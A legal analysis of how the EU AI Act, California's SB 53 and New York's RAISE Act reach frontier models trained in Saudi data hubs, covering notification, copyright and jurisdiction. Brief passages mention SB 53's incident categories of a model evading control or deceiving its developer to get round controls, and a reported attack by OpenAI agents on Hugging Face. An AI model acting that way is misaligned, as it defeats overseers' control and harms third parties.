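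If the US government ran a private hub in Riyadh, that paragraph might well cover it, and an American technician who assaulted an American colleague there could face a federal charge. An extended hub is harder to fit within the paragraph, since a company would be using the site for its own business. In either case, the paragraph would not bring in rules on training, because it extends only criminal law.

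A frontier-model statute would apply in a hub because of the hub's status only if its drafters included a similar sentence, or if the two governments had a clause in their agreement and domestic legislation to give it effect. Neither is difficult to write, but it would be simpler to choose a trigger that doesn't depend on territory, such as the developer's nationality.

### A hub under a member state's law and the Union market

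For the purposes of the AI Act, a French or German hub abroad does not become part of the European Union just because French or German law governs it. The EU's founding treaties fix the territory where EU law applies, and they exclude the Faroe Islands even though the islands are part of the Kingdom of Denmark. Even a member state's sovereignty over a place therefore does not necessarily make it part of the Union, and France's right to have its law govern a hall in Riyadh is much less than sovereignty. France and Saudi Arabia could not enlarge the Union market by a bilateral agreement, because changing the treaties requires the consent of all the member states.

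The governing law also makes no difference once a model leaves the hub. An operator that sells access to customers in Lyon makes the model available on the Union market, and would do so from a hub under Japanese law as well. If it licenses the model only to a Saudi bank that runs it in the same hub, the model has not entered the Union market, even if French contract law governs the licence.

### Which law a federal guest brings

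The Saudi draft refers to the guest country's laws and regulations. For a hub under American law, that phrase could be read to include or exclude state laws such as California's SB 53. The federal government would have to sign the bilateral agreement, because the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties. A French hub mostly avoids this problem.

If the guest country's law meant only US federal law, a hub would have export controls and patents but very little contract law, which can't be what an operator wants. Americans mostly rely on state law for contracts, property and injuries. In the Tehran case, the Ninth Circuit observed that "state or Iranian law" would have determined Iran's liability if the suit had gone ahead. State law therefore has to apply somehow, but the draft gives no method for choosing among the fifty states.

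The difficulty is greatest for a typical American developer, incorporated in Delaware with its head office in San Francisco. In a virtual hub, the designated law must come from the country where the customer is "domiciled or incorporated", which here is the United States on either ground. If Saudi officials used the same test to choose a US state, incorporation would lead to Delaware, while domicile might lead to California, since American courts treat a company as at home both where it is incorporated and where it has its principal place of business. The developer could perhaps influence the choice by stating its preference in the hosting contract.

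The choice between California and Delaware law has little effect on whether SB 53 binds a San Francisco company. A company there that trains a frontier model meets the statute's trigger wherever the chips are. If the hub brings in California law, SB 53 applies in the hub under the same condition as in California. If the hub brings in Delaware law, SB 53 still binds the company in San Francisco, because Saudi Arabia's choice of Delaware law does not release the company from its duties under California law.

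The choice could greatly affect enforcement. In a virtual hub, Saudi authorities would help enforce final orders from the designated state's courts. O'Connell says these orders may concern the production, disclosure or preservation of customer content. California's attorney general enforces SB 53. If Saudi officials took "the United States" to mean the federal government, they might not help enforce a California court order for training records. Al Tamimi summarises the draft as granting data sovereignty to designated foreign states "or other relevant authorities". That phrase may leave room for California, but the summary does not identify those authorities.

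A similar problem arises in the European Union. If France is the designated state, its courts and public authorities have jurisdiction over the content, but the European Commission, which is not a French authority, supervises general-purpose AI models. A cautious agreement with France would name the Commission, just as one with the United States would list the US states whose authorities Saudi Arabia will recognise.

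### "Exclusive jurisdiction" and third states

Read literally, the draft would give the designated state "exclusive jurisdiction" over customer content in a virtual hub, shutting out every other country. An American developer in a virtual hub under US law might hope to use this provision against the European Commission, the South Korean government or any other non-US regulator.

The wording cannot remove another country's jurisdiction, because it would be part of a Saudi statute. Saudi Arabia can tell its own courts and police to leave customer content alone and promise to help the designated state. A bilateral agreement would not change this, since a treaty generally binds only the states that have joined it. If the American developer released its model in Germany, the European Commission could apply the AI Act because of that release, and the developer's arrangements with Saudi Arabia would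 be no defence.

The clause also covers only content. A foreign regulator would normally direct its demands at the developer, for instance by ordering it to test a model or fining it for failing to report an accident. These demands concern the company's conduct, and the regulator can enforce them against any staff, offices and bank accounts the company has in the regulator's country, without claiming authority over the files in Riyadh.

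The clause also does not give the designated state powers that it does not have under its own law. According to Al Tamimi's summary, that state's authorities exercise "appropriate oversight, investigation and enforcement powers" over customer content. But a French regulator has only the powers that French and EU legislation give it, and a Saudi statute cannot order it to investigate. In a virtual hub, the designated state may not have signed any agreement.

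*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, argues that a government claiming jurisdiction over a data centre does not necessarily gain control of the equipment or the data. Saudi Arabia's clause affects this control more than it affects claims of jurisdiction. If a third state wanted the Saudi police to seize a developer's files, Riyadh would probably refer it to the designated state instead.

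A third state may also get access to data in the zone through the cloud provider. The United States passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after struggling to get data that American companies stored in foreign data centres, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) recounts. The Act lets American authorities demand data that a provider under US jurisdiction controls, wherever the provider keeps it. Suppose a French developer trains a model in a virtual hub whose Saudi-incorporated provider is a subsidiary of an American cloud company. Under the draft, French authorities would have exclusive jurisdiction over the training data and weights. An American court could still order the parent to produce them if it found that the parent controlled the subsidiary's files. The court might give some weight to the parent's argument that compliance would break Saudi or French law, but the Saudi promise of exclusivity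 would not bind it.

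## Release in the EU market: how the AI Act reaches models trained elsewhere

Article 2(1)(a) applies the AI Act to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, whether they are "established or located within the Union or in a third country" and regardless of where the model was trained.

Under Article 3, a provider is a company or other body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The release counts only if the model is supplied for distribution or use in the Union "in the course of a commercial activity". A company can meet these conditions without owning chips or employing anyone in Europe.

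The Act reaches further for AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool, than it does for models. Article 2(1)(c) also covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output that is used in the Union, and the Act has no equivalent clause for models. If a Saudi bank ran a model in Riyadh and emailed the resulting analyses to clients in Frankfurt, the clause could cover the bank's AI system but would not by itself impose duties on the model's developer.

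### What counts as release

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of how a developer places a model on the market, such as first offering it in the Union through an API (a connection that lets other companies' software query the model), a cloud service, a download or a phone app. Copying the model onto a customer's own servers also counts, as does some internal use, chiefly where the developer depends on the model to serve its customers.

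If a developer in Riyadh uploads a model's weights to a public repository for download in Europe, it has placed the model on the EU market. The company that runs the repository does not become the provider by hosting the weights.

A harder case is a service that Europeans can reach but that the developer never aimed at them. Suppose a Saudi company launches an Arabic chatbot, charges in riyals, and finds that a few hundred people in Marseille have signed up. The guidelines refer to the *Blue Guide*, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, for general guidance on what placing on the market means. For online sales, the handbook's test is whether the seller targets users in the Union, judged by factors such as the languages, currencies and delivery areas it offers. Being accessible in Europe is not enough. The Saudi company would have a fair argument that it doesn't target the Union.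 But the Commission wrote the handbook mainly with physical goods in mind, and a company that knowingly keeps several hundred paying customers in France is supplying them, even if its website isn't aimed at them. The company could remove the doubt by blocking European sign-ups.

Several companies may take part in a training run, but usually only one is the provider. In the example of the Canadian developer that rents Singaporean chips in an Emirati-run building in Saudi Arabia, the developer is the provider once it sells the model in Germany. The chip owner and the building operator have no duties under the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. If a Saudi ministry's technology company pays a contractor to train a model and then releases it under its own name, the technology company is the provider, even if its staff never worked on the training code. For a consortium, the European Commission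 usually treats the coordinator as the provider but decides case by case.

### The duties and their dates

Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act contain most of the duties, and Article 52 adds a duty to notify the Commission. Some duties apply to every provider, and others apply only if the model carries systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

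| Duty | Article | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on the model, including its training and testing, and give it to the AI Office on request | 53(1)(a) | All providers, except for open-source models without systemic risk |
| Give information to companies that build the model into their own products | 53(1)(b) | The same |
| Adopt a policy to comply with EU copyright law | 53(1)(c) | All providers |
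| Publish a summary of the content used for training | 53(1)(d) | All providers |
| Appoint an authorised representative in the Union | 54 | Providers outside the Union, except for open-source models without systemic risk |
| Notify the Commission of the model | 52(1) | Providers of models that pass 10^25 operations |
| Test the model, and assess and reduce systemic risks | 55(1)(a) and (b) | Providers of models with systemic risk |
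| Report serious incidents | 55(1)(c) | The same |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack | 55(1)(d) | The same |

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises compliance with these duties. Before releasing a model in the Union, a foreign provider must appoint in writing an authorised representative, a person or company in the Union that deals with the Office on its behalf. The representative must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the release. A developer in a Saudi hub therefore cannot lawfully sell its model in Europe without giving someone there a file on its training run. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the file's contents, which include the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use.

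The duty to protect physical infrastructure also extends to the data zone. The developer may be renting the server hall, so it needs a contract that obliges the Saudi operator to control access and report break-ins. In its guidelines, the European Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's parameters, as incidents that providers must report. If an intruder copied a covered model's parameters from the hall in Riyadh, the developer would have to tell the AI Office, even if nobody in Europe had noticed anything wrong.

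The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which summarises the full guidelines.

Whether that deadline applies depends on what counts as the same model. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, the long first computation that gives the model its general abilities, and to include whatever the provider does to the model afterwards. A company that released a model in Europe in June 2025 and fine-tuned it in a Saudi hub a year later would still have the same model and the later deadline. If it did a new large pre-training run in the hub, it would have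 a new model, and the duties would apply without the extra time.

This broad idea of a lifecycle also lets the Act apply to training itself. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks throughout the lifecycle, so if a model trained in Riyadh is intended for release in the EU, these duties begin when training starts. The definition of a general-purpose model weighs against this reading, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release.

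### Notifying before the run begins

The duty to notify applies earliest. Under Article 52(1), a provider must tell the Commission "without delay", and within two weeks at most, once a model passes 10^25 operations or the provider knows that it will. Companies reserve chips months ahead, so the legislators reasoned in recital 112, one of the numbered explanations at the start of the Act, that a provider can know before training ends whether its model will pass the threshold.

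In its guidelines the European Commission moves the moment forward to the planning stage. A provider should take these steps:

1. Before the large pre-training run, estimate all the computation that will go into the model, including later fine-tuning.
2. If the estimate passes 10^25, notify the Commission within two weeks.
3. If it doesn't, keep track of actual and expected use during training and afterwards, and notify if the total is going to pass the threshold after all.

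The notification should give the estimate, to two significant figures, and describe how the provider arrived at it. Providers submit it online, so a developer in Riyadh can file from there. Article 52 does not require the developer to wait for permission before training.

At the speed assumed earlier for Humain's first 18,000 chips, a training run passes 10^25 operations after 6.4 days and reaches about 2.2 × 10^25 after fourteen. A developer that finished its estimate on the morning the run began and then took the full two weeks to notify the Commission would be reporting a model already at more than twice the threshold. The requirement to notify "without delay" is therefore more important than the two-week limit.

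A provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, carries no systemic risk. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The provider may try to show that the model is much less capable than the most advanced ones, but it cannot rely on its own precautions, because the Commission still counts a controlled risk as a risk. A developer could not take its model out of the category by pointing to the guarded hall in Riyadh and its strict access rules, although those measures would help it meet its duties.

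### A developer that has not decided

Suppose a Riyadh company plans a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations and has not decided whether to sell the model in Europe. The run will pass the threshold, but it is less clear whether the company must notify the European Commission before starting.

The wording of Article 52(1) favours a duty to notify before release. The two-week notice period runs from when the provider knows that the model will pass the threshold, and the article doesn't mention a release date. Early notice would also lose much of its purpose if a company could postpone it by delaying a decision about sales. In one passage, the European Commission's FAQ describes the duty as applying to providers "when developing a model with systemic risk".

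The argument against a duty starts from Article 2(1)(a), which applies the Act to providers that place models on the Union market. A company that has released nothing has not done so. Article 2(1)(a) would still require a release even if the definition of provider covered anyone who "develops" a model. The definition could be read literally that way, with the words about placing a model on the market applying only to companies that have one developed for them, but the Commission's FAQ applies that condition to developers as well.

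If meeting the threshold were enough, a Chinese laboratory training a model solely for Chinese users would have to notify the European Commission. The EU would have trouble showing a genuine connection with that training run, and the Commission has not claimed one. When it explained the transition in 2025, the Commission expected notifications from providers that were training, or planning to train, a model with systemic risk "with a view to placing the model on the market". The FAQ likewise refers to such models "to be placed on the EU market". Both passages concern the start of the rules in August 2025 and do not directly address a developer that has not decided whether to release in the EU, but they make intention to release there the most plausible test.

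Under that test, a company must notify before training only if it plans to sell in Europe. An undecided company must notify once it decides to sell there. Because it will often have passed the threshold long before then, the sensible reading is that the two-week notification period starts with that decision. The Act doesn't settle this, and only the Court of Justice could.

Intention is hard to prove, so the Commission would presumably look at what the company did. An established developer that sells its last three models in Germany, keeps a representative in Dublin and budgets for European revenue will struggle to claim that it has not decided whether to release its next model in the EU. The same claim would be far more believable from a new Saudi company that trains an Arabic model for Gulf ministries.

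A cautious company that hasn't decided whether to release its model in Europe would probably notify anyway. It would disclose two figures and a method, and could still decide not to release there. A company that stays silent and later releases the model risks a dispute about when it decided to do so. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can also classify the model on its own initiative and fine the provider. But some developers would rather not tell a foreign regulator the size of a training run that they have kept secret from competitors.

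### Keeping a model out of Europe

A developer can also try to stay outside the Act by refusing to supply Europe, but other companies may build its model into products that they sell there. Suppose the Riyadh company licenses its model to a software firm in Singapore, which puts it into an accounting program and sells the program in Spain. In the Commission's terms, the Singapore firm is the downstream actor and the Riyadh developer is the upstream actor.

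Section 3.1.3 of the European Commission's guidelines covers this case. Once the program goes on sale in Spain, the model inside it counts as placed on the Union market, even though the developer supplied it in Singapore. The developer is then the model's provider and has all the duties, unless it has excluded distribution and use of the model in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way", including its use in products intended for sale there. In that case, the Singapore firm becomes the provider.

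The guidelines contain no sample clause for such an exclusion, but existing licences show how much the wording matters. Tencent's community licence for its Hunyuan models seems clear enough. It grants rights worldwide except in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and forbids use of the models in those places. Meta's licence terms for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models, which handle images and text, withhold rights from people and companies based in the Union but let European end users have products that contain the models. A company in Singapore could therefore sell such a product in Spain without breaking the licence, and Meta would probably still be the model's provider.

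An exclusion clause might also fail if the developer's conduct contradicts it. If the Riyadh company excluded Europe in its licence and then sold access to a customer in Lyon, it would have placed the model on the market itself. The case is less clear if it licenses the model, with Europe excluded, to a sister company in Dubai that sells a chatbot to Europeans. The guidelines do not address related companies, but an exclusion that the developer's own group ignores is hardly unequivocal.

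Where the exclusion works, the firm that becomes the provider can barely perform its duties. The Singapore firm would have to document a training run it never saw and publish a summary of data it never held. For a model above 10^25 operations, it would also have to assess the risks of a system whose internal workings the developer may refuse to share. The firm would probably drop either the model or the Spanish market. That would protect European users from an undocumented model, but it would leave the training run in Riyadh as unregulated as before.

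The legal basis for shifting the duties is also open to challenge. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has one developed, and the Singapore firm only bought access to a finished one. The Commission's reading avoids a gap the legislators can't have wanted, in which models enter the Union with nobody responsible for them, but its guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice. If the court preferred the literal definition, the Commission would have to either pursue the developer despite its exclusion or pursue nobody.

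The European Commission also treats a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of the modified version if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A European firm might download weights that a Riyadh developer published without any training figures. If the original model carries systemic risk and the firm cannot estimate how much compute was used to train it, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A firm above the threshold has to document only its own changes and data, not the original training run.

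### A copyright duty that follows the model

Developers copy enormous numbers of texts and images to train a model, and each country's copyright law covers the copying done in that country. Copies made in a Riyadh data hall would ordinarily fall under Saudi law, although the governing-law clauses of the draft hub law might complicate this. A French novelist whose book was copied there has no obvious claim under French copyright law for that copying.

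The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, in the High Court in London in 2023. It alleged, among other things, that Stability had infringed its copyright by training on millions of its pictures. Getty dropped that claim during the trial in June 2025 because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom.

Getty kept a second copyright claim, that the finished model was itself an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the UK. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (November 2025), the judge accepted that an intangible thing like a model could in principle be such a copy, but she rejected the claim because the model's weights do not store or reproduce the photographs. Getty won only a narrow point about its trade marks and obtained permission to appeal on the copyright claim.

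Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires every provider to have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, including by identifying and respecting opt-outs. A 2019 EU directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for computer analysis unless the owner has opted out by reserving its rights, which for online material requires a notice that software can read. Recital 106 extends the policy requirement to every provider on the Union market, "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training take place. The legislators' stated reason was that no company should gain a commercial advantage in Europe by training under weaker copyright rules elsewhere.

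A Riyadh developer selling in Europe is therefore required to have respected the novelist's opt-out, even though French copyright law did not cover the copying. Even if Stability could have defeated Getty's training claim by pointing to foreign servers, that argument would not have excused it from the AI Act's copyright policy duty for a model on the Union market.

Lawyers can object that a recital can only explain a law's articles, not add duties to them. Article 53(1)(c) itself requires only a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and if that law doesn't cover copying in Riyadh, the policy seems to require nothing there. The Commission's best reply is that the article specifically names the opt-outs. Most foreign providers copy mainly abroad, so on the narrow reading the duty would require almost nothing of the very companies legislators were worried about. This reply fits the law's purpose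 better than its wording, and a developer with a large fine at stake would have good reason to challenge it in court.

The policy duty also gives rights owners less than copyright would, because the novelist cannot sue for its breach and must rely on the AI Office to enforce it. She may learn from the public summary of training content that the developer used a collection containing her book, but the summary need not include where the copying took place, which Getty could not prove.

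Copyright law itself may still apply to a foreign-trained model if the model contains copies. A week after the Getty judgment, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this memorisation was a reproduction. On that view, a company that puts the weights on a server in Munich makes a copy in Germany, wherever it trained them. The English and German courts disagree on whether a model can be a copy of the works it was trained on, although the works and the evidence differed.

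The duty to respect copyright opt-outs is a heavier burden than the notification duty for a developer that has not decided whether to sell in Europe. The developer can send a notification late, but it cannot easily remove millions of books from a finished model. The European Commission excuses providers from retraining only where it is impossible, and only for models they placed on the market before August 2025. A Riyadh company that ignores European opt-outs in 2027 and decides in 2028 to sell in Europe might have to train its model again. A company that wants to keep the option of selling there therefore has to follow the EU rule from the first day of data collection.

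### Changes to the rules and the first requests

The 2026 amendments to the Act mostly concern other matters. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a note last updated in October 2026, reports that the Council and Parliament adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 29 May 2026. The regulation mainly delays deadlines for high-risk AI systems, such as those in recruitment or medical devices, and bans systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

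The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 were still the current version on its website in late August 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* mentions guidelines on general-purpose AI from 18 July 2026, probably a mistake for 18 July 2025. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has since answered questions from companies, including who becomes responsible for a model after someone modifies it.

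For practical detail, providers mostly rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures that a company can sign to show that it complies. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, which only formal European standards can do. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

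In the first year the AI Office relied on informal talks with companies, with mixed results. In March 2026 an official complained that the larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including the compulsory summary of training data (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The Office planned to continue the talks after August 2026 and to use its formal powers where the talks fell short.

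The Commission used its investigatory powers within weeks of gaining them. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. The first concerned safety, security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training content and had not joined the informal talks. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is more likely to be right because his firm acts as the EU representative of model providers.

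The requests suggest how the Office would approach a developer in a data zone. According to Mätzler, the Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models are general-purpose and carry systemic risk, and to have appointed a representative. A Riyadh company with European customers would face those questions early, and the Office could easily tell from Brussels if it had no representative.

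In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on recent safety incidents, according to a Rapporteur report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. That year's incidents included an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. Both companies sell models in the Union, so the Commission could ask them these questions without claiming any authority over the places where the incidents began.

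The steps reported up to early December 2026 were requests for information, and no provider had publicly contested the Act's reach to models trained abroad. In an open letter that Uuk also summarises, The Future Society and other groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, including those about compute.

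## Having trained the model: California's SB 53 and other US state laws

A developer can stay outside the EU AI Act by keeping its model out of Europe, but the duties in California's SB 53 fall on whoever trains a frontier model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has no clause on where the developer or its chips must be located. Read literally, it covers a Saudi company that trains a model in Riyadh for Saudi customers. A California court would probably not go that far, partly because of state case law and partly because of the US Constitution.

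### Who counts as a frontier developer

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", meaning one above the 10^26 threshold. The definition includes a person who has started training and intends to use that much computing power. At the speed assumed earlier, Humain's first 18,000 chips would need 64 days to reach the threshold, but a company planning such a run would be a frontier developer from the first day of training, even if the run failed for good in the second week.

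Under SB 53, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. The European Commission also counts much of the computation that other models use to generate training data. SB 53 doesn't mention this computation, so the same model could have a lower total in California than in the EU.

Companies that modify other people's models may not be covered at all. Suppose a Riyadh company downloads a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own. The total is over the threshold, but the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power the person itself has used or intends to use, so the company probably isn't one. The original developer isn't one either, because it stopped at 9 × 10^25.

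Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. A state-owned Saudi developer with no sales would therefore be large if its parent holding company earned enough from banks or mines. It is less clear whether the Saudi state itself counts as a "person" whose other companies' revenues must be included.

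SB 53 counts affiliates only towards revenue. If a San Francisco company trains a model through a Saudi subsidiary, the law's definition of a frontier developer does not attribute that training to the parent. California's attorney general could argue that the parent "initiated" the run if its engineers designed it in San Francisco and started it over a network. That argument would cover most realistic arrangements, but not a subsidiary that planned and ran the training with its own staff.

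### The duties and what starts them

| Duty | Who has it | What starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a plan for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Being one |
| Publish a transparency report on the model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model |
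| Report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | All | Discovering the incident |
| Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | All | Discovering that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | All | Making a statement |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | All | Employing such staff |

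Large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of the risks of using their models internally. This duty matters most for models that are never released. According to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), the main duties were already in force in July 2026. Most of the additions due in 2027 are reports that the state must publish.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. The victims need not be in California.

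SB 53's definition of deployment has no geographic limit either. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If a San Francisco company trained a model in Riyadh and licensed it only to a Saudi bank, SB 53 would still require the company to publish a transparency report on its website, giving the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. The EU AI Act's duties for model providers would not apply.

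The framework requirement is the duty most likely to affect work inside the data center. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased model weights against theft and tampering. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these frameworks. Developers write their own standards, and breaking them is a violation. If a company's framework requires two employees to approve every transfer of weights, the company must follow that rule in Riyadh too, and it should write the rule into its contract with the Saudi operator.

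SB 53's incident reporting is narrower than Europe's. Theft of the weights from the Riyadh hall is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, whereas the European Commission counts the theft itself as a serious incident. The other three kinds are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception of this kind counts even if nobody is injured, so a reportable incident could happen during a training run. The 15-day report goes to California, but the 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the incident, which for an accident in Riyadh could well be the Saudi civil defence.

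Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller developers have duties under the same chapter but face no fine for ignoring them, although their safety staff can still sue over retaliation. According to the Assembly committee, the bill's supporters agreed to lower the maximum penalty from $10 million, raise the revenue threshold from $100 million, and drop a requirement for independent audits to reduce opposition.

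### Where the breach happens

California courts presume that the legislature did not intend a statute with no territorial clause to govern events outside the state, unless a contrary intention is "clearly expressed or reasonably to be inferred" from the statute's language, purpose or history. The leading modern case is *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011). Three instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona taught customers to use Oracle's software, mostly in their home states and sometimes in California. The California Supreme Court held that the state's overtime law covered the full days and weeks they worked in California, but that they could not use California's Unfair Competition Law to claim for overtime worked in other states. Oracle had decided at its California headquarters not to pay them overtime. But an unlawful pay policy harms nobody until the employer fails to pay, and the agreed facts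 did not show that the failure had happened in California.

For SB 53, a court would therefore have to work out where a breach takes place. SB 53 requires a developer to write, publish and follow documents and to file reports, and a San Francisco company does most of that at its head office. The statute doesn't forbid or limit any training run. The run in Riyadh matters only because it makes the company a frontier developer. A court could fine the company for failing to publish a framework, without applying California law to anything in Saudi Arabia. The company would have a better defence if the complaint came from a safety engineer who lived and worked in Riyadh and lost her job there, since her position would be close to that of the Oracle instructors.

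A Saudi developer with no staff, office or customers in California would write its documents, or fail to write them, in Riyadh. The attorney general could argue that a failure to file an incident report happens in Sacramento, where the report is due. That argument goes too far, because it would let any legislature treat foreign conduct as local by requiring a report on it.

The stronger argument for applying SB 53 to foreign training runs is the statute's purpose. The legislature wanted warning of serious risks from frontier models, and a model trained in Riyadh could harm Californians as badly as one trained in Oakland. The legislature had also written a territorial limit into an earlier law on training data, which the bill's official summary describes as applying to AI systems "made publicly available to Californians". SB 53 has no such words, and the legislature added that courts should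 construe it liberally.

The Saudi developer would answer that the presumption applies precisely because the words are missing. The bill's findings begin with California's own lead in AI and treat the major developers as companies that already publish safety frameworks. Governor Newsom did write of shaping AI policy "beyond our borders" in the signing statement that the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes. But he was offering the law as a blueprint for other states, which has no effect until another legislature copies it. On balance, the presumption should protect a developer with no link to California, but a developer that sells access to people in Los Angeles loses most of that protection, at least for the model it sells there.

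### The Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate and foreign commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against such commerce or unduly burden it. Companies used to argue that a state law is also invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states, and SB 53 would have been an obvious target for that argument.

The Supreme Court rejected that rule in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, and nearly all the farms affected are in other states. The producers argued that California was regulating farming in Iowa. The justices disagreed about how to weigh the law's burdens against its benefits, but none defended the producers' rule. In a footnote, Justice Gorsuch distinguished laws that directly regulate transactions taking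 place wholly outside the state between people with no connection to it.

The Commerce Clause gives the San Francisco developer little help after *Ross*, because SB 53 treats local and outside companies alike and its burden is mostly paperwork. A Saudi developer with Californian customers is in much the same position as an Iowa pig farmer under *Ross*. One without Californian customers could rely on Gorsuch's footnote and on a stricter test for foreign trade. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down a local property tax on Japanese shipping containers, partly because it kept the federal government from speaking "with one voice" in trade relations. If the US government were negotiating a hub agreement with Saudi Arabia, a California lawsuit over a training run in Riyadh would raise a similar concern.

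### Getting the developer into court

Even if SB 53 applies, the attorney general has to sue in a court with power over the defendant. An American court can hear any claim against a company that is at home in the court's state. The San Francisco company is at home in California because its head office is there, so jurisdiction over it is easy to establish.

*Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014) shows that a foreign company's general presence in a state counts for little in establishing jurisdiction. Argentine residents sued the German carmaker in California, alleging that its Argentine subsidiary had collaborated with the military dictatorship in kidnapping and killing workers. The suit failed because the Supreme Court held that Daimler was not at home in California, even though its American subsidiary sold large numbers of cars there.

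A company can be sued outside its home jurisdiction only over claims connected with its own dealings in the state where the suit is brought. A Saudi developer's obvious link to California is buying chips from Nvidia, which has its headquarters in Santa Clara, but buying equipment is not enough to give California courts jurisdiction. In *Helicopteros Nacionales v. Hall* (1984), a Colombian company had bought most of its helicopters in Texas and sent pilots there for training, and the Supreme Court still held that Texas courts could not hear a claim over a crash in Peru. A claim that a Saudi developer published no framework is equally unrelated to its purchases from Nvidia.

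Selling the model to Californians creates a much stronger link to the state. The Ninth Circuit held in *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025) that a Californian could sue a Canadian company in California for allegedly putting tracking software on his phone, even though the company treated customers everywhere alike. If a Riyadh developer charges Californians for a chatbot without publishing a transparency report on it, a California court could probably hear a lawsuit over the missing report. The developer might avoid that by blocking Californian users.

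State ownership could give a company such as Humain another defence. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects some state-owned companies as well as governments, but it has an exception for commercial activity with a sufficient link to the United States. Selling chatbot subscriptions in California would probably fall within the exception. If California's attorney general won, he would still have to collect the penalty, and a Saudi court would be unlikely to enforce it.

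### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has the territorial limit that SB 53 lacks. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. Governor Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027 and bring the law much closer to SB 53, but keep the territorial limit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* suggests that the limit may help the law withstand legal challenges.

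A developer that trains a model in Riyadh and sells it in Manhattan deploys it in New York, whether the developer is based in San Francisco or Saudi Arabia. If the San Francisco developer licenses the model only to a Saudi bank, SB 53 applies but the RAISE Act doesn't. The word "operating" extends the RAISE Act further, because a model that answers queries from a data centre in Buffalo operates in New York even if all its customers are in Canada.

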